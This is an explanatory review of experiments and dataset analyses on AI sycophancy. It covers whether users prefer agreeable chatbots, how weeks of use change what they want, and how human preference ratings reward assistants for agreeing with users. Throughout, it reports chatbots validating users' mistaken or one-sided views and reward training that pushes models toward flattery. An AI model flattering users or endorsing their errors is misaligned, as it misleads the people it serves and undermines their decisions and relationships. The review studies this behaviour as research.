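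Hall and Hart reached a similar result with more personal conversations, in an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. According to Lee (2026) in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article about the experiment, 438 people chose a relationship problem they cared about and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their view, one challenged it and one was a popular model with its default behaviour. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more than the challenging one and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot affected people's enjoyment and how deeply they engaged with the problem in much the same way as the validating one.

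The wording of a rating question could therefore affect which assistant people rate higher. A developer who asked Hall and Hart's participants whether they would use the chatbot again would have favoured validation, while one who asked how much they had learned would have favoured challenge. A thumbs-up button doesn't specify a question, so each user decides what it means.

### When extra agreement lowered the ratings

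*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that people don't always want more agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 US adults ten decisions each, drawn at random from a set of 30. The decisions included how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to invest some money and whether to support a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or spent about three minutes talking to a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

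The baseline chatbot behaved much like ChatGPT. The more sycophantic chatbot had one additional instruction, to help participants feel confident about their leaning and their reasons. Even the baseline was sycophantic by Conlon and Schwardmann's measure, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. With the additional instruction, that share rose to 77%.

After each conversation, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it had been on five-point scales. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the baseline. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, a difference that was only marginally significant. The researchers acted on this last answer for a random 1% of participants, so each answer had a small chance of taking effect.

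These effects are tiny, and with about 10,000 conversations in the experiment, a substantial average preference for extra agreement in these tasks is very unlikely. The choice of model had a larger effect. Participants rated GPT-5.2 more useful than GPT-4o by 0.18 points and asked for it again about 5 percentage points more often.

The chatbots also narrowed the gap between the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions. Without a chatbot, their choices were about one standard deviation apart. Talking to the baseline chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the effect of a sycophantic chatbot on these tasks, and 82.3% expected it to widen the gap.

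The most likely explanation is that 38% of the considerations the baseline chatbot raised went against the participant's leaning, and some of these were new to the participant. On questions with a correct answer, people made smaller errors after talking to the baseline chatbot. Conversations with the more sycophantic chatbot left the gap between the two groups almost unchanged, so sycophancy still had an effect.

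This doesn't contradict the effects on personal conflicts, because the studies made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot, while Cheng and colleagues compared an endorsing reply with a critical one. Some of the difference in willingness to apologise may have arisen because criticism made people more willing, but the experiments can't show how much. Also, few people are as attached to their first thought about an investment puzzle as to their side of a quarrel, and Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy could have stronger effects where identity or ego is involved.

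### How much agreement people want

Together, the experiments suggest that people rate ordinarily agreeable assistants higher than critical ones, but that making an assistant even more agreeable raises ratings little, if at all. People rated critical assistants lower in three of the four projects. In the fourth, which had no critical assistant, an already agreeable chatbot got slightly lower ratings when it was made to agree more. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the level of validation users like best.

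If people have a preferred level of agreement, training on their ratings moves the assistant towards it. This can make a candid assistant too agreeable, but once it reaches that level, it shouldn't become more agreeable unless the level rises. In the two-answer illustration, by contrast, raters who liked agreement always rewarded more of it, so the assistant could end up agreeing all the time.

Getting used to an assistant wouldn't be enough to keep agreement rising. If people's preferred level of agreement drifts towards the level their assistant provides, as in Wei and colleagues' model, the drift stops once the two match. For agreement to continue rising, people would have to want more than they currently get, much as someone used to salty food may start adding extra salt, or errors in training would have to keep pushing the assistant past the level people like.

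The average can also level off even when users disagree. Some of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants may have wanted much more validation and others much less. This would matter if an assistant learned to tell them apart, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues.

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models from eight companies on the opening messages from their experiment. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but models released since 2024 showed no significant trend towards more sycophancy. A strong feedback loop should have produced a rise, so this is some evidence against one, but it isn't decisive. Developers may have counteracted the pressure from ratings, and first replies to economic questions may miss changes in how assistants handle personal ones.

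### What a single session leaves open

None of these experiments shows that using an assistant created or strengthened a preference for agreement. The preference participants already had may predate chatbots, or it may partly result from earlier use, since many people recruited in 2026 had already used assistants.

If using AI strengthens people's taste for agreement, agreement should raise heavy users' ratings more than light users'. Cheng and colleagues tested whether participants' characteristics, including how much they used AI, changed the effect of agreement on ratings, and found no significant differences. But the test could easily have missed one. If half of the 800 people in the live chat were heavy users, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the groups only if it was at least about 0.56 points, which is more than the agreeable assistant's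 average lead of 0.46.

Even a clear difference between frequent and infrequent users would be hard to interpret, because people choose how much to use AI. Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants who used AI at least weekly rated the chatbots as considerably more useful and enjoyable than others did. Using AI may have made them like it more, or they may use it often because they already liked it. These frequent users also moved further from their initial leanings after talking to the baseline chatbot, so they showed no sign of being easier to mislead.

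Conlon and Schwardmann's design comes closer to testing a short-term change in standards, because each participant used both chatbots in random order. Someone who has just talked to the more flattering chatbot might find the baseline cold by comparison. If this contrast had caused the baseline's effect on decisions, the effect should have grown as participants used more chatbots. The effect was similar in the first five tasks and the last five, with no trend across the ten.

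That result concerns decisions, but the contrast with a more sycophantic chatbot could lower a chatbot's ratings without changing what people decide. Researchers could test this with ratings from the same experiment, by comparing how people rated the baseline chatbot after a more sycophantic conversation with how they rated it after making a decision alone. Lower ratings after the sycophantic conversation would show that people's standards can shift within an hour, but not whether the shift would last until the next day.

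In the live chats about real conflicts, people felt more strongly that they were in the right after eight turns with an agreeable chatbot. If that conviction lasts, they may give a lower rating to a later answer that takes the other person's side, even if their general taste for agreement hasn't changed. Researchers could test this by asking both groups a week later to rate the same candid answer about their conflict, along with a candid answer about an unrelated problem. If people who had used the agreeable chatbot gave lower ratings to only the first answer, that would point to a change in belief, while lower ratings for both would suggest a broader change in what people reward.

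## What weeks of use do to what people want from an assistant

A single session gives people little time to get used to an assistant. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, people averaged fewer than four exchanges per policy discussion. The third link of the loop concerns what happens after many conversations. Three research teams have followed users for three or four weeks and found that people's feelings about assistants change with use, but not all in the same direction. None of the teams measured how people rate disagreement afterwards.

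### Liking a warm assistant less but wanting it more

For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues gave people versions of the open model Llama-3.1-70B that differed in how *relationship-seeking* they were. A relationship-seeking assistant jokes, expresses simulated emotions, talks about itself as if it had lived a life and signals that it cares about the user. A relationship-avoiding one is formal and impersonal.

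The researchers controlled the model's warmth with a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern of numbers added to its internal activity while it writes. They multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to produce five versions of the model, from coldest to warmest. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, the steered model barely changed, while models that relied on written instructions changed a lot.

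In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About half discussed personal and emotional topics, and the rest debated UK policy. Of those who began the conversations, 91% finished, and dropout didn't differ between versions, so it probably doesn't explain the results. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

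After each conversation, people rated the assistant from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the two warm versions 11 points more engaging than the two cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points, as engagement ratings had fallen by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and risen by 0.19 for the cold ones. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between warm and cold versions at any stage.

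The falling ratings of the warm versions look like habituation, but the shrinking lead is hard to interpret because each person rated only the version they were using. As a hypothetical example, suppose people used to a warm assistant rate it 64 and would rate a cold one 50, while people used to a cold assistant rate it 60 and would rate a warm one 74. The warm assistant's measured lead would be only 4 points, even though both groups would rate it 14 points higher than the cold one.

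The lead could therefore have shrunk because people lost interest in warmth, or because each group came to judge its assistant against what the group was used to. To find out which, researchers would have to show each group the other group's assistant, because only a loss of interest would show up in side-by-side comparisons.

People enjoyed the warm versions less over time, but their attachment grew. Research on addiction distinguishes *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can enjoy cigarettes less than before and still crave them.

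Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by how sad people felt each week that their conversations had finished. On average, users of the warm versions scored 6 points higher than users of the cold ones, and their sadness rose faster over the month. Most of the rise came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose daily access, so part of it may be a reaction to the study ending.

At the end, participants rated how likely they were to seek companionship from AI in future. Users of the warm versions scored 5.8 points higher than users of the cold ones, after adjustment for their answers at the start. In the trial with a single session, the gap a month later was 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Repetition seems to matter, although the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one session or a month of them.

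Kirk and colleagues also classified each person by whether their liking and wanting of the assistant rose or fell. Both rose for 45% of people, and both fell for 18%. For 14%, liking rose while wanting fell. The remaining 23% came to want the assistant more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency. This pattern was more common with the warm versions, by about one person in every 23. The classification doesn't account for the size of each change, so a person whose ratings barely moved could count as showing signs of dependency.

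The moderately warm version, with a multiplier of 0.5, was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while the warmest scored lower on both. The single-session experiments similarly suggest that people have a preferred level of agreement. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 had a warmth equivalent to a multiplier of 0.28, and newer models tend to be warmer than older ones. A fixed preference for moderate warmth could explain that trend.

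Because liking and wanting diverge, the effect on training could depend on what a developer measures. If the developer asks users how engaging a conversation was, warm assistants may have a smaller advantage among experienced users than among newcomers. But if the developer keeps whichever version people return to more, their growing attachment could increase that advantage.

It is also unclear whose ratings to trust. If use distorts people's preferences, newcomers' ratings are more reliable than those of experienced users. But Kirk and colleagues argue that early ratings overstate how much people will enjoy a relationship-seeking assistant in the long run. A developer that discarded experienced users' ratings to avoid distortion would also lose the evidence that the assistant's appeal had faded.

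### Three weeks with an assistant that takes the user's side

Warmth and agreement are different, and *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) varied agreement more directly. Its agreeable version of GPT-4o affirmed users' views and reasoning. A neutral version presented several perspectives without taking sides, and a second step removed any remaining affirmation from its replies. Some of the paper's studies also included a challenging version, which pointed out contradictions and flaws in users' reasoning. All three versions had the same instructions on tone and format.

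The first three of their five studies were about the support people want and get from assistants. In the first, 228 people described a personal problem and rated how much different kinds of support would matter to them. They wanted considerably more emotional support and reassurance about their strengths from someone close to them than from an AI. In the second, 391 people talked to either the agreeable or the neutral version about a problem. Those who used the agreeable one felt they had received more of both kinds of support, but not more useful information.

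In the third study, 592 people imagined later discussing the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. After talking to the agreeable assistant, they expected to need more effort to make this person understand them (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26). These effects are small, but they concern a conversation with someone else, so they are closer to the third link than a rating of the assistant would be.

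The fourth study followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. Most had 12 conversations with an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of the assistant, and a fourth group had none. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Each week, participants said how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assigned assistant and from close friends and family.

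People generally still leaned towards friends and family over the assistant, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the agreeable assistant than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and persisted. This could mean that people's preferences changed quickly and then settled. It could equally mean that they found the agreeable assistant a better confidant from the beginning, with no change in what they wanted from a confidant.

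The survey taken before the conversations can't show whether participants came to like agreement more or only their own assistant more. It covered AI chatbots in general, while the weekly surveys covered the participant's own assistant. To separate the two, researchers would need to ask how people react to an assistant they haven't used before.

Of the reactions measured after every session, only feeling understood increased over time. It rose slightly with both the agreeable and neutral versions of the assistant, but faster with the agreeable one, even though neither had any memory of earlier conversations. Participants' mood after sessions and their certainty about their views stayed level or fell slightly.

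Users of the agreeable version were also less satisfied with their social interactions, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for the neutral version, though they didn't spend less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the agreeable assistant raised the standard by which people judged human company. Users of the neutral version felt better understood by other people than by the assistant, by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points for users of the agreeable version.

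If an assistant can raise people's standard for friends, it might also raise their standard for other assistants, and a candid answer could then seem less understanding than it used to. The loop requires this kind of change. But the evidence for a raised standard is indirect. People in the agreeable group didn't feel significantly less understood by other humans than people in the neutral group did. The researchers link the assistant to lower satisfaction through a statistical analysis, but they didn't vary the measures in it separately, so something else could have affected those measures.

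Ibrahim and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that an assistant that always takes the user's side makes other people look worse. In a study of another 1,099 people, they found that one conversation with the agreeable version didn't make users blame the other person in a conflict more than one with the neutral version did. They didn't test whether blame builds up over several weeks.

In the fifth study, 500 new participants had a short conversation with each unlabeled version and chose one to continue with. Of these participants, 54.6% chose the agreeable version, well above the one-third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

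People made these choices after three brief conversations, so the choices show what they wanted at the outset, not after weeks of use. The results are compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people didn't want extra agreement, because the alternative in that study was already agreeable, while the alternatives here didn't affirm users.

Offering people the same choice at the end of the three-week study would have been more informative about the loop. If, say, 60% of people who had used the agreeable version chose it, but only 50% of people who had used the challenging version chose the agreeable one, prior use would have changed which assistant people selected. Even then, people might have preferred whichever version was familiar.

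### Learning whom to confide in

Trying something can also change a person's choices by correcting a mistaken expectation. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or with another participant, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their choice. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in another. The AI and the human listeners had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

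Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger for their next emotional conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. But the choices people made before the conversation suggest that this gap is not evidence that five minutes with an AI greatly increases the desire to talk to one.

| Conversation partner | Chose AI before | Chose AI afterwards | Change |
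|---|---|---|---|
| AI (529 people) | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 points |
| Human stranger (415 people) | 62.2% | 45.5% | −16.7 points |

About two-thirds of the gap came from people preferring humans more after talking to one. Another 5.5 points existed before the conversations. The two questions were worded slightly differently, so the changes are approximate, but the AI conversation clearly didn't cause most of the gap.

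People's beliefs changed in a way that fits this. Before the conversation, they expected strangers to be much more judgmental than an AI. Those who then talked to a stranger rated strangers 1.23 points less judgmental on a seven-point scale. Those who talked to an AI raised their estimate of its emotional support by 1.07 points. Both groups seem to have found their partner better than expected in at least one respect, which can explain what they chose next without any change in their underlying wants.

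After a conversation with an AI, people who had originally wanted a human were more likely to choose an AI next time than similar people whom the researchers had assigned to a human. The researchers asked immediately after the conversation, so the effect could have been temporary.

Shi and colleagues looked for longer-lasting changes in a 28-day experiment with OpenAI. Participants used ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day and were randomly assigned to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. On the first and last days, they said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could name both an AI and a human.

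| Topic of daily conversations | Would choose AI, first day | Would choose AI, last day | Would choose a human, first day | Would choose a human, last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Preference for AI rose only where people had personal conversations or were free to have them. Using ChatGPT every day for other purposes didn't make people more willing to confide in it. This suggests that people learn what an assistant is good for from what they do with it, and that familiarity alone doesn't make them want more from it in every role.

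People who received more validation of their feelings were also more likely to choose AI at the end. Each additional standard deviation of validation was associated with about twice the odds of choosing AI. But the researchers didn't randomly vary validation. Users who talk more about their feelings give an assistant more to validate, and they may have been more likely to choose AI anyway.

The 28-day results also include only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mainly because many others missed daily tasks or surveys. People who found the conversations tedious were probably more likely to stop. Their absence could make the average change between the first and last days larger than it would have been among everyone who enrolled, though it can't by itself make a person's answer change.

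If experience with an assistant changes what people want mainly by correcting their expectations, the effect should level off. Once people know how supportive an assistant is, they learn little from another month of the same support. What they have learned could still affect training if people who have found an assistant comforting start to rate it as they would a confidant.

### What people do after a chatbot that always agrees

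An agreeable assistant might also change how people react when someone disagrees with them. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this within a single session in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*. First, 83 students discussed with a GPT-3.5 chatbot whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. The chatbot either always agreed, always disagreed or gave one argument for each side. The students then discussed the same question by text with a person who, unknown to them, was working for the researchers. Following a script, this person disagreed with every student at first and gradually moved towards a consensus.

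Students who had used the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement with this person most often, in 49% of the coded rounds of conversation, compared with 39% after the balanced chatbot and 31% after the opposing one. This counts against the idea that agreement makes people less tolerant of being contradicted, since those students should then have resisted most. Explicit disagreement was about equally rare in all three groups, at 11 to 14% of rounds, and the other replies were ambiguous or mixed.

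Song and colleagues suggest that the students copied the chatbot's agreeable style. Copying it wouldn't necessarily change how they rate disagreement. For example, someone can pick up a habit of saying "good point" and still prefer people who share their views.

The evidence for imitation is also fairly weak. The percentages count rounds, and each student contributed about six on average. The statistical test treated replies as independent, but replies from the same student tend to be similar, so the result looked more certain than it was. Neither the agreeing nor the opposing chatbot had a significantly different effect from the balanced one, so it isn't clear whether the agreeing chatbot made students more agreeable or the opposing one made them less so.

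The students' comments on the person they had talked to are perhaps more relevant to ratings. Among students with a positive impression, those who had used the opposing chatbot mostly praised the person's reasoning, while those who had used the agreeing one more often mentioned friendliness. Both groups were describing the same scripted arguments. An assistant may therefore affect which qualities people look for in an answer, and someone looking for friendliness would probably rate a blunt correction lower. But these groups were small, and Song and colleagues don't report whether the groups' numerical ratings of the person differed.

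People could also become less receptive because an AI keeps disagreeing with them. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) looked for this reaction among 55 experts who always received AI advice. Those who had encountered more disagreement in the first phase were no less likely to accept the AI's advice later. This result doesn't support the idea that candour gradually makes people stop listening, but the analysis could easily have missed an effect because the sample was so small and the amount of disagreement did not vary at random.

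### How these results fit together

Most of the findings are compatible because the researchers asked people about different things. A person can find a warm assistant less exciting after a month and still expect to miss it. The same person can feel that it understands them almost as well as their friends do, yet think its advice is no more useful than a plainer assistant's. They may choose it again because they have learned that it is a decent listener. All of this could be true even if they are no less willing than before to hear that they are wrong.

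Two studies do conflict on whether people feel more understood by an assistant over time. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, this feeling declined by 1.7 points a week on a 100-point scale, and slightly faster with warmer versions. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, it rose. Topics may explain part of the difference, since everyone in Ibrahim and colleagues' study sought personal advice, while half of Kirk and colleagues' participants debated policy. The measures also differed, because Kirk and colleagues combined feeling understood with feeling connected and asked only once a week. Affirmation may also make people feel understood for longer than displays of friendship do.

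That last explanation depends on the difference between relationship-seeking and agreement. A relationship-seeking assistant can tell someone, with jokes and obvious affection, that their business plan will fail, while an agreeable one can approve the plan in one dry sentence. In Kirk and colleagues' policy debates, every version argued for the proposal under discussion, whatever the user thought of it, so the relationship-seeking versions disagreed with some users and agreed with others.

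Warmth and agreement still tend to go together in practice. When Kirk and colleagues tested the model on standard measures of sycophancy, its score rose from 36.9% at a multiplier of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, though participants encountered a somewhat narrower range of multipliers. Some of the reaction to warmth in the trial may have been a reaction to agreement, especially in conversations about personal problems. Ibrahim and colleagues had the reverse problem, because removing affirming language from the neutral version probably also made it seem colder.

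The policy debates provide existing data for studying agreement. Participants recorded their support for each proposal before discussing it, so researchers could identify the conversations where the assistant argued against the user. They could check whether people rated these conversations lower than those where it argued on their side, and whether the gap grew over the 20 sessions. If the gap grew faster among users of the warm versions, a warm assistant would have made people less tolerant of its disagreement. The analysis couldn't isolate the effect of an agreeable assistant, since nobody randomly assigned people to one.

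### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have given some people an agreeable assistant and others a candid one for weeks, then had both groups rate the same answers that disagreed with them. Kirk and colleagues came close to measuring a change in preferences. Before the trial, they asked participants to describe their ideal AI assistant on scales such as cold to warm and tool to friend. They didn't repeat these questions at the end, so they couldn't compare the answers to see whether a month with a warm assistant changes the kind of assistant people want.

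A direct test would randomly assign people to an agreeable or a candid version of the same model for about eight weeks. The versions should be equally warm, knowledgeable and wordy, and differ only in whether they challenge the user when there is good reason to. Ideally, the researchers would also vary warmth separately, using four versions, to learn whether agreeableness or warmth changes what people want from an assistant.

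Before and after the eight weeks, everyone would choose between the same pairs of answers. In some pairs, one answer would go along with a user's mistake and the other would correct it, with style and length matched as closely as possible. Other pairs would involve no user opinion and differ only in clarity or accuracy. If using the agreeable assistant also changed people's choices in these pairs, they would have become worse or less careful judges in general, not just fonder of agreement.

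Some of the pairs should concern the participant's own work, because people may react differently to criticism of themselves. Each person could submit a plan or a piece of writing at the start, and the researchers could prepare two answers to it then and keep them until the end, so that neither answer depends on what happened during the eight weeks. The rating screen shouldn't identify either answer as coming from the participant's assistant, because the ratings could then reflect loyalty to a familiar product.

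The experiment wouldn't need an unusually large sample. Suppose it needs to detect a difference of 0.2 between the groups in the bonus they give to agreement. In the business-plan example, that difference would lower the share choosing the candid answer from 62% to about 57%. If each person judges 20 pairs, and people's tendencies to choose candid answers have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about 230 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues had roughly 340 people in each of their four groups.

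A difference of that size would matter to a developer because, with the optimisation strength used in that example, it would reduce the trained assistant's share of candid answers from 92% to 82%.

The experiment could also estimate the adaptation rate in Wei and colleagues' model, which assumes that people's preferences drift towards what they are shown. If one assistant always agreed and the other was always candid, a difference of 0.2 after eight weeks would correspond to people moving about 1.3% of the remaining distance each week. A four-week experiment would detect only rates of about 2.6% or more.

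Testing people again four weeks after they stopped using the assistants would help distinguish the possible causes. So would asking them to judge some answers as if they were comments from an editor.

| Result in the agreeable group, compared with the candid group | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Chooses candid answers less often, and still does four weeks later | A lasting change in taste |
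| Chooses them less often at first, but not four weeks later | A temporary change in the standard of comparison |
| Chooses them less often from an assistant, but not from an editor | A change in beliefs about what assistants are for |
| Gives all answers lower star ratings, but makes the same choices | A general change in how generously people rate |
| Chooses candid answers more often | Habituation to agreement |

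Researchers usually try to prevent carry-over, in which using one assistant affects how people judge the next. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), for example, compared exercise-coaching chatbots that differed in empathy, with each person using more than one version. It lists possible carry-over as a problem with this design. But carry-over is the effect that matters for the loop, and researchers could look for it in existing studies of this kind by comparing people who used the same versions in different orders.

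Some people may stop using their assistant before the study ends, so the researchers should pay everyone, including them, to complete the final ratings. Comparing the groups as originally assigned would then measure how individuals change. A second comparison, restricted to people still using their assistant, would show the ratings a developer would receive. If the groups differed only in the second comparison, that would suggest the mix of raters had changed.

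Participants' use of other assistants would be a bigger complication. Almost half of the participants in the 28-day study by Shi and colleagues already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week. If people in both groups kept using their usual assistant for most purposes, a few minutes a day with an experimental one might make little difference, and a null result would be weak evidence about the effects of heavy use. The assigned version would have to replace people's usual assistant, so a company that runs one would have to cooperate.

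## How strongly existing preference datasets reward agreement

Researchers can use large public collections of past ratings to measure how much raters favored agreement. If the ratings are dated, they could also show whether raters came to favor it more over time. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would show whether agreeable assistants change their raters' preferences.

### Finding agreement in stored choices

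The usual method is to score both answers in each comparison for how far they agree with the user, and then to calculate a gap:

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{preferred answer agrees more}) - P(\text{preferred answer agrees less})$$

A positive gap doesn't prove agreement bias, because the agreeing answer may be better. Researchers can control statistically for other qualities or check whether the user was right.

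Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, held other qualities constant. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early dataset, and had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(\alpha_1\varphi_1 + \dots + \alpha_{23}\varphi_{23})$$

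where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\varphi_i$ is +1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the difference in scores built up from features, and each weight $\alpha_i$ is the credit that raters gave one feature when the others were equal.

The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in comparisons not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone was more predictive. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so agreement could raise an even chance to at most about 56%.

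Even an advantage this small could matter after training. A 56% win rate corresponds to a score lead of 0.24, which would raise the agreeing answer's share from 50% to 77% at the optimisation strength in the business-plan example. But real answers differ in many ways at once. Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model, which had learned partly from these data, to pick the best of up to 32 answers. Picking from more answers reduced two kinds of sycophancy, but some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

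Raters can also favour agreement because they can't tell that an answer is wrong. In another test, Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers a persuasive answer that endorsed a misconception and an answer that explained why it was wrong. The crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Better-informed raters would fix this problem, but they might still prefer agreement.

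Other studies suggest that some of the apparent preference for agreement is a preference for comfort or enthusiasm. In 1,404 requests for personal advice from three datasets, *ELEPHANT* (2025) found that preferred answers contained more emotional validation and indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. LMArena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, found that answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. An answer that praises a business plan is usually both agreeable and enthusiastic, so a simple comparison of agreeable and disagreeable answers attributes some of the effect of tone to agreement.

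### Checking whether the user was right

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta used a language model as a grader, giving it written rules and worked examples. The grader first labels each claim a user makes as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then scores the answer from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation) and flags answers that agree with a claim they should have corrected. On two test sets totaling 398 examples, the grader matched human judgments 92 to 93% of the time.

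The analysis sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user had made a claim. This left 41,783 graded instances: 18,060 from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena and 10,964 from Community Alignment, where annotators choose among four answers. Splitting each four-way choice into pairs gave 32,891 comparisons.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap | Wins for the more agreeable answer, ties excluded |
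|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena reward agreement about equally when one answer agrees more than the other. HH-RLHF has the larger gap only because its answers differ in agreement more often.

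Grading with two other language models also gave positive gaps in all three datasets, and the gap was always smallest in Community Alignment. But any two graders chose the same answer as more agreeable, or both chose a tie, in only 54 to 61% of pairs. Random grading errors would shrink a real gap towards zero, so the true gaps may be somewhat larger than those in the table.

The gaps vary considerably with what the user claimed.

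| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, raters rewarded agreement much more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. Chatbot Arena's largest gap in this table is in cases where users had misjudged a moral question or another person, which is where agreement does the most harm. Community Alignment's raters may have slightly preferred the more challenging answer in those cases.

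Some of these slices may be small, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues set the minimum at just over 100 comparisons. At that size, chance could move the gap by roughly 14 points either way. The Arena figure would still be clearly positive, but the −2.3 might be no different from zero.

Arena voters didn't always favour agreement with users who were wrong. The gap was −3.5 when those users had signalled that they welcomed criticism, but +18.8 in contested cases where users seemed closed to it. Voters may partly have been rewarding answers for responding as the user had asked.

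### What the gaps mean for the simple story

The Meta results weaken a common explanation of sycophancy, that people generally prefer agreement and so training on their ratings teaches assistants to flatter. Much of the raters' preference for agreement was for answers where agreeing was correct, and Community Alignment's raters barely favored agreement overall. Training on human ratings would therefore not automatically reward flattery.

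Some of the gap also comes from raters' reasonable dislike of being wrongly contradicted. When exactly one of two Arena answers wrongly challenged the user, that answer won 26% of the time, compared with 55% when exactly one wrongly agreed. The corresponding figures were 41% and 58% for HH-RLHF, and 39% and 50% for Community Alignment.

The 55% win rate matters more than it may seem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report a gap of only 2 points for Arena, mainly because both answers got the same verdict in 80% of comparisons. Shapira and colleagues' analysis of mixed pairs showed that such comparisons can't teach a reward model whether to favour unwarranted agreement. In the other 20%, a 55% win rate corresponds to a score lead of 0.21, enough to raise the share of wrongly agreeing answers from 50% to 74% at an optimisation strength of 5. This calculation is rough because it ignores all other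 differences between the answers, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't test what a model trained on the data would learn.

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports a similar pattern in a newer collection of more than 100,000 comparisons. Raters favoured substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1, yet their pooled choices still taught models sycophancy. Raters can care much more about quality than about agreement and still favour the more agreeable response when two are equally good.

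Assistants can also become more agreeable without any human rater. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model against an AI judge whose scoring rules stressed values such as supportiveness and courtesy. The model wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% under rules that stressed the opposite values. The researchers had chosen the 20 values because these seemed likely to have this effect. In a third experiment, placing a description of the user directly before the question raised wrongful agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models, with no further training. So if later assistants agree more, the cause may be AI judges or personalisation rather than changes in the raters.

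### Why the three datasets differ

The raters' tasks differed across the datasets. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers imagined that they had written the request. Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such raters reward agreement more. Community Alignment's annotators took part in a project that, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, aimed to bring a broader set of voices into training. They may have thought more carefully about whose values an answer served.

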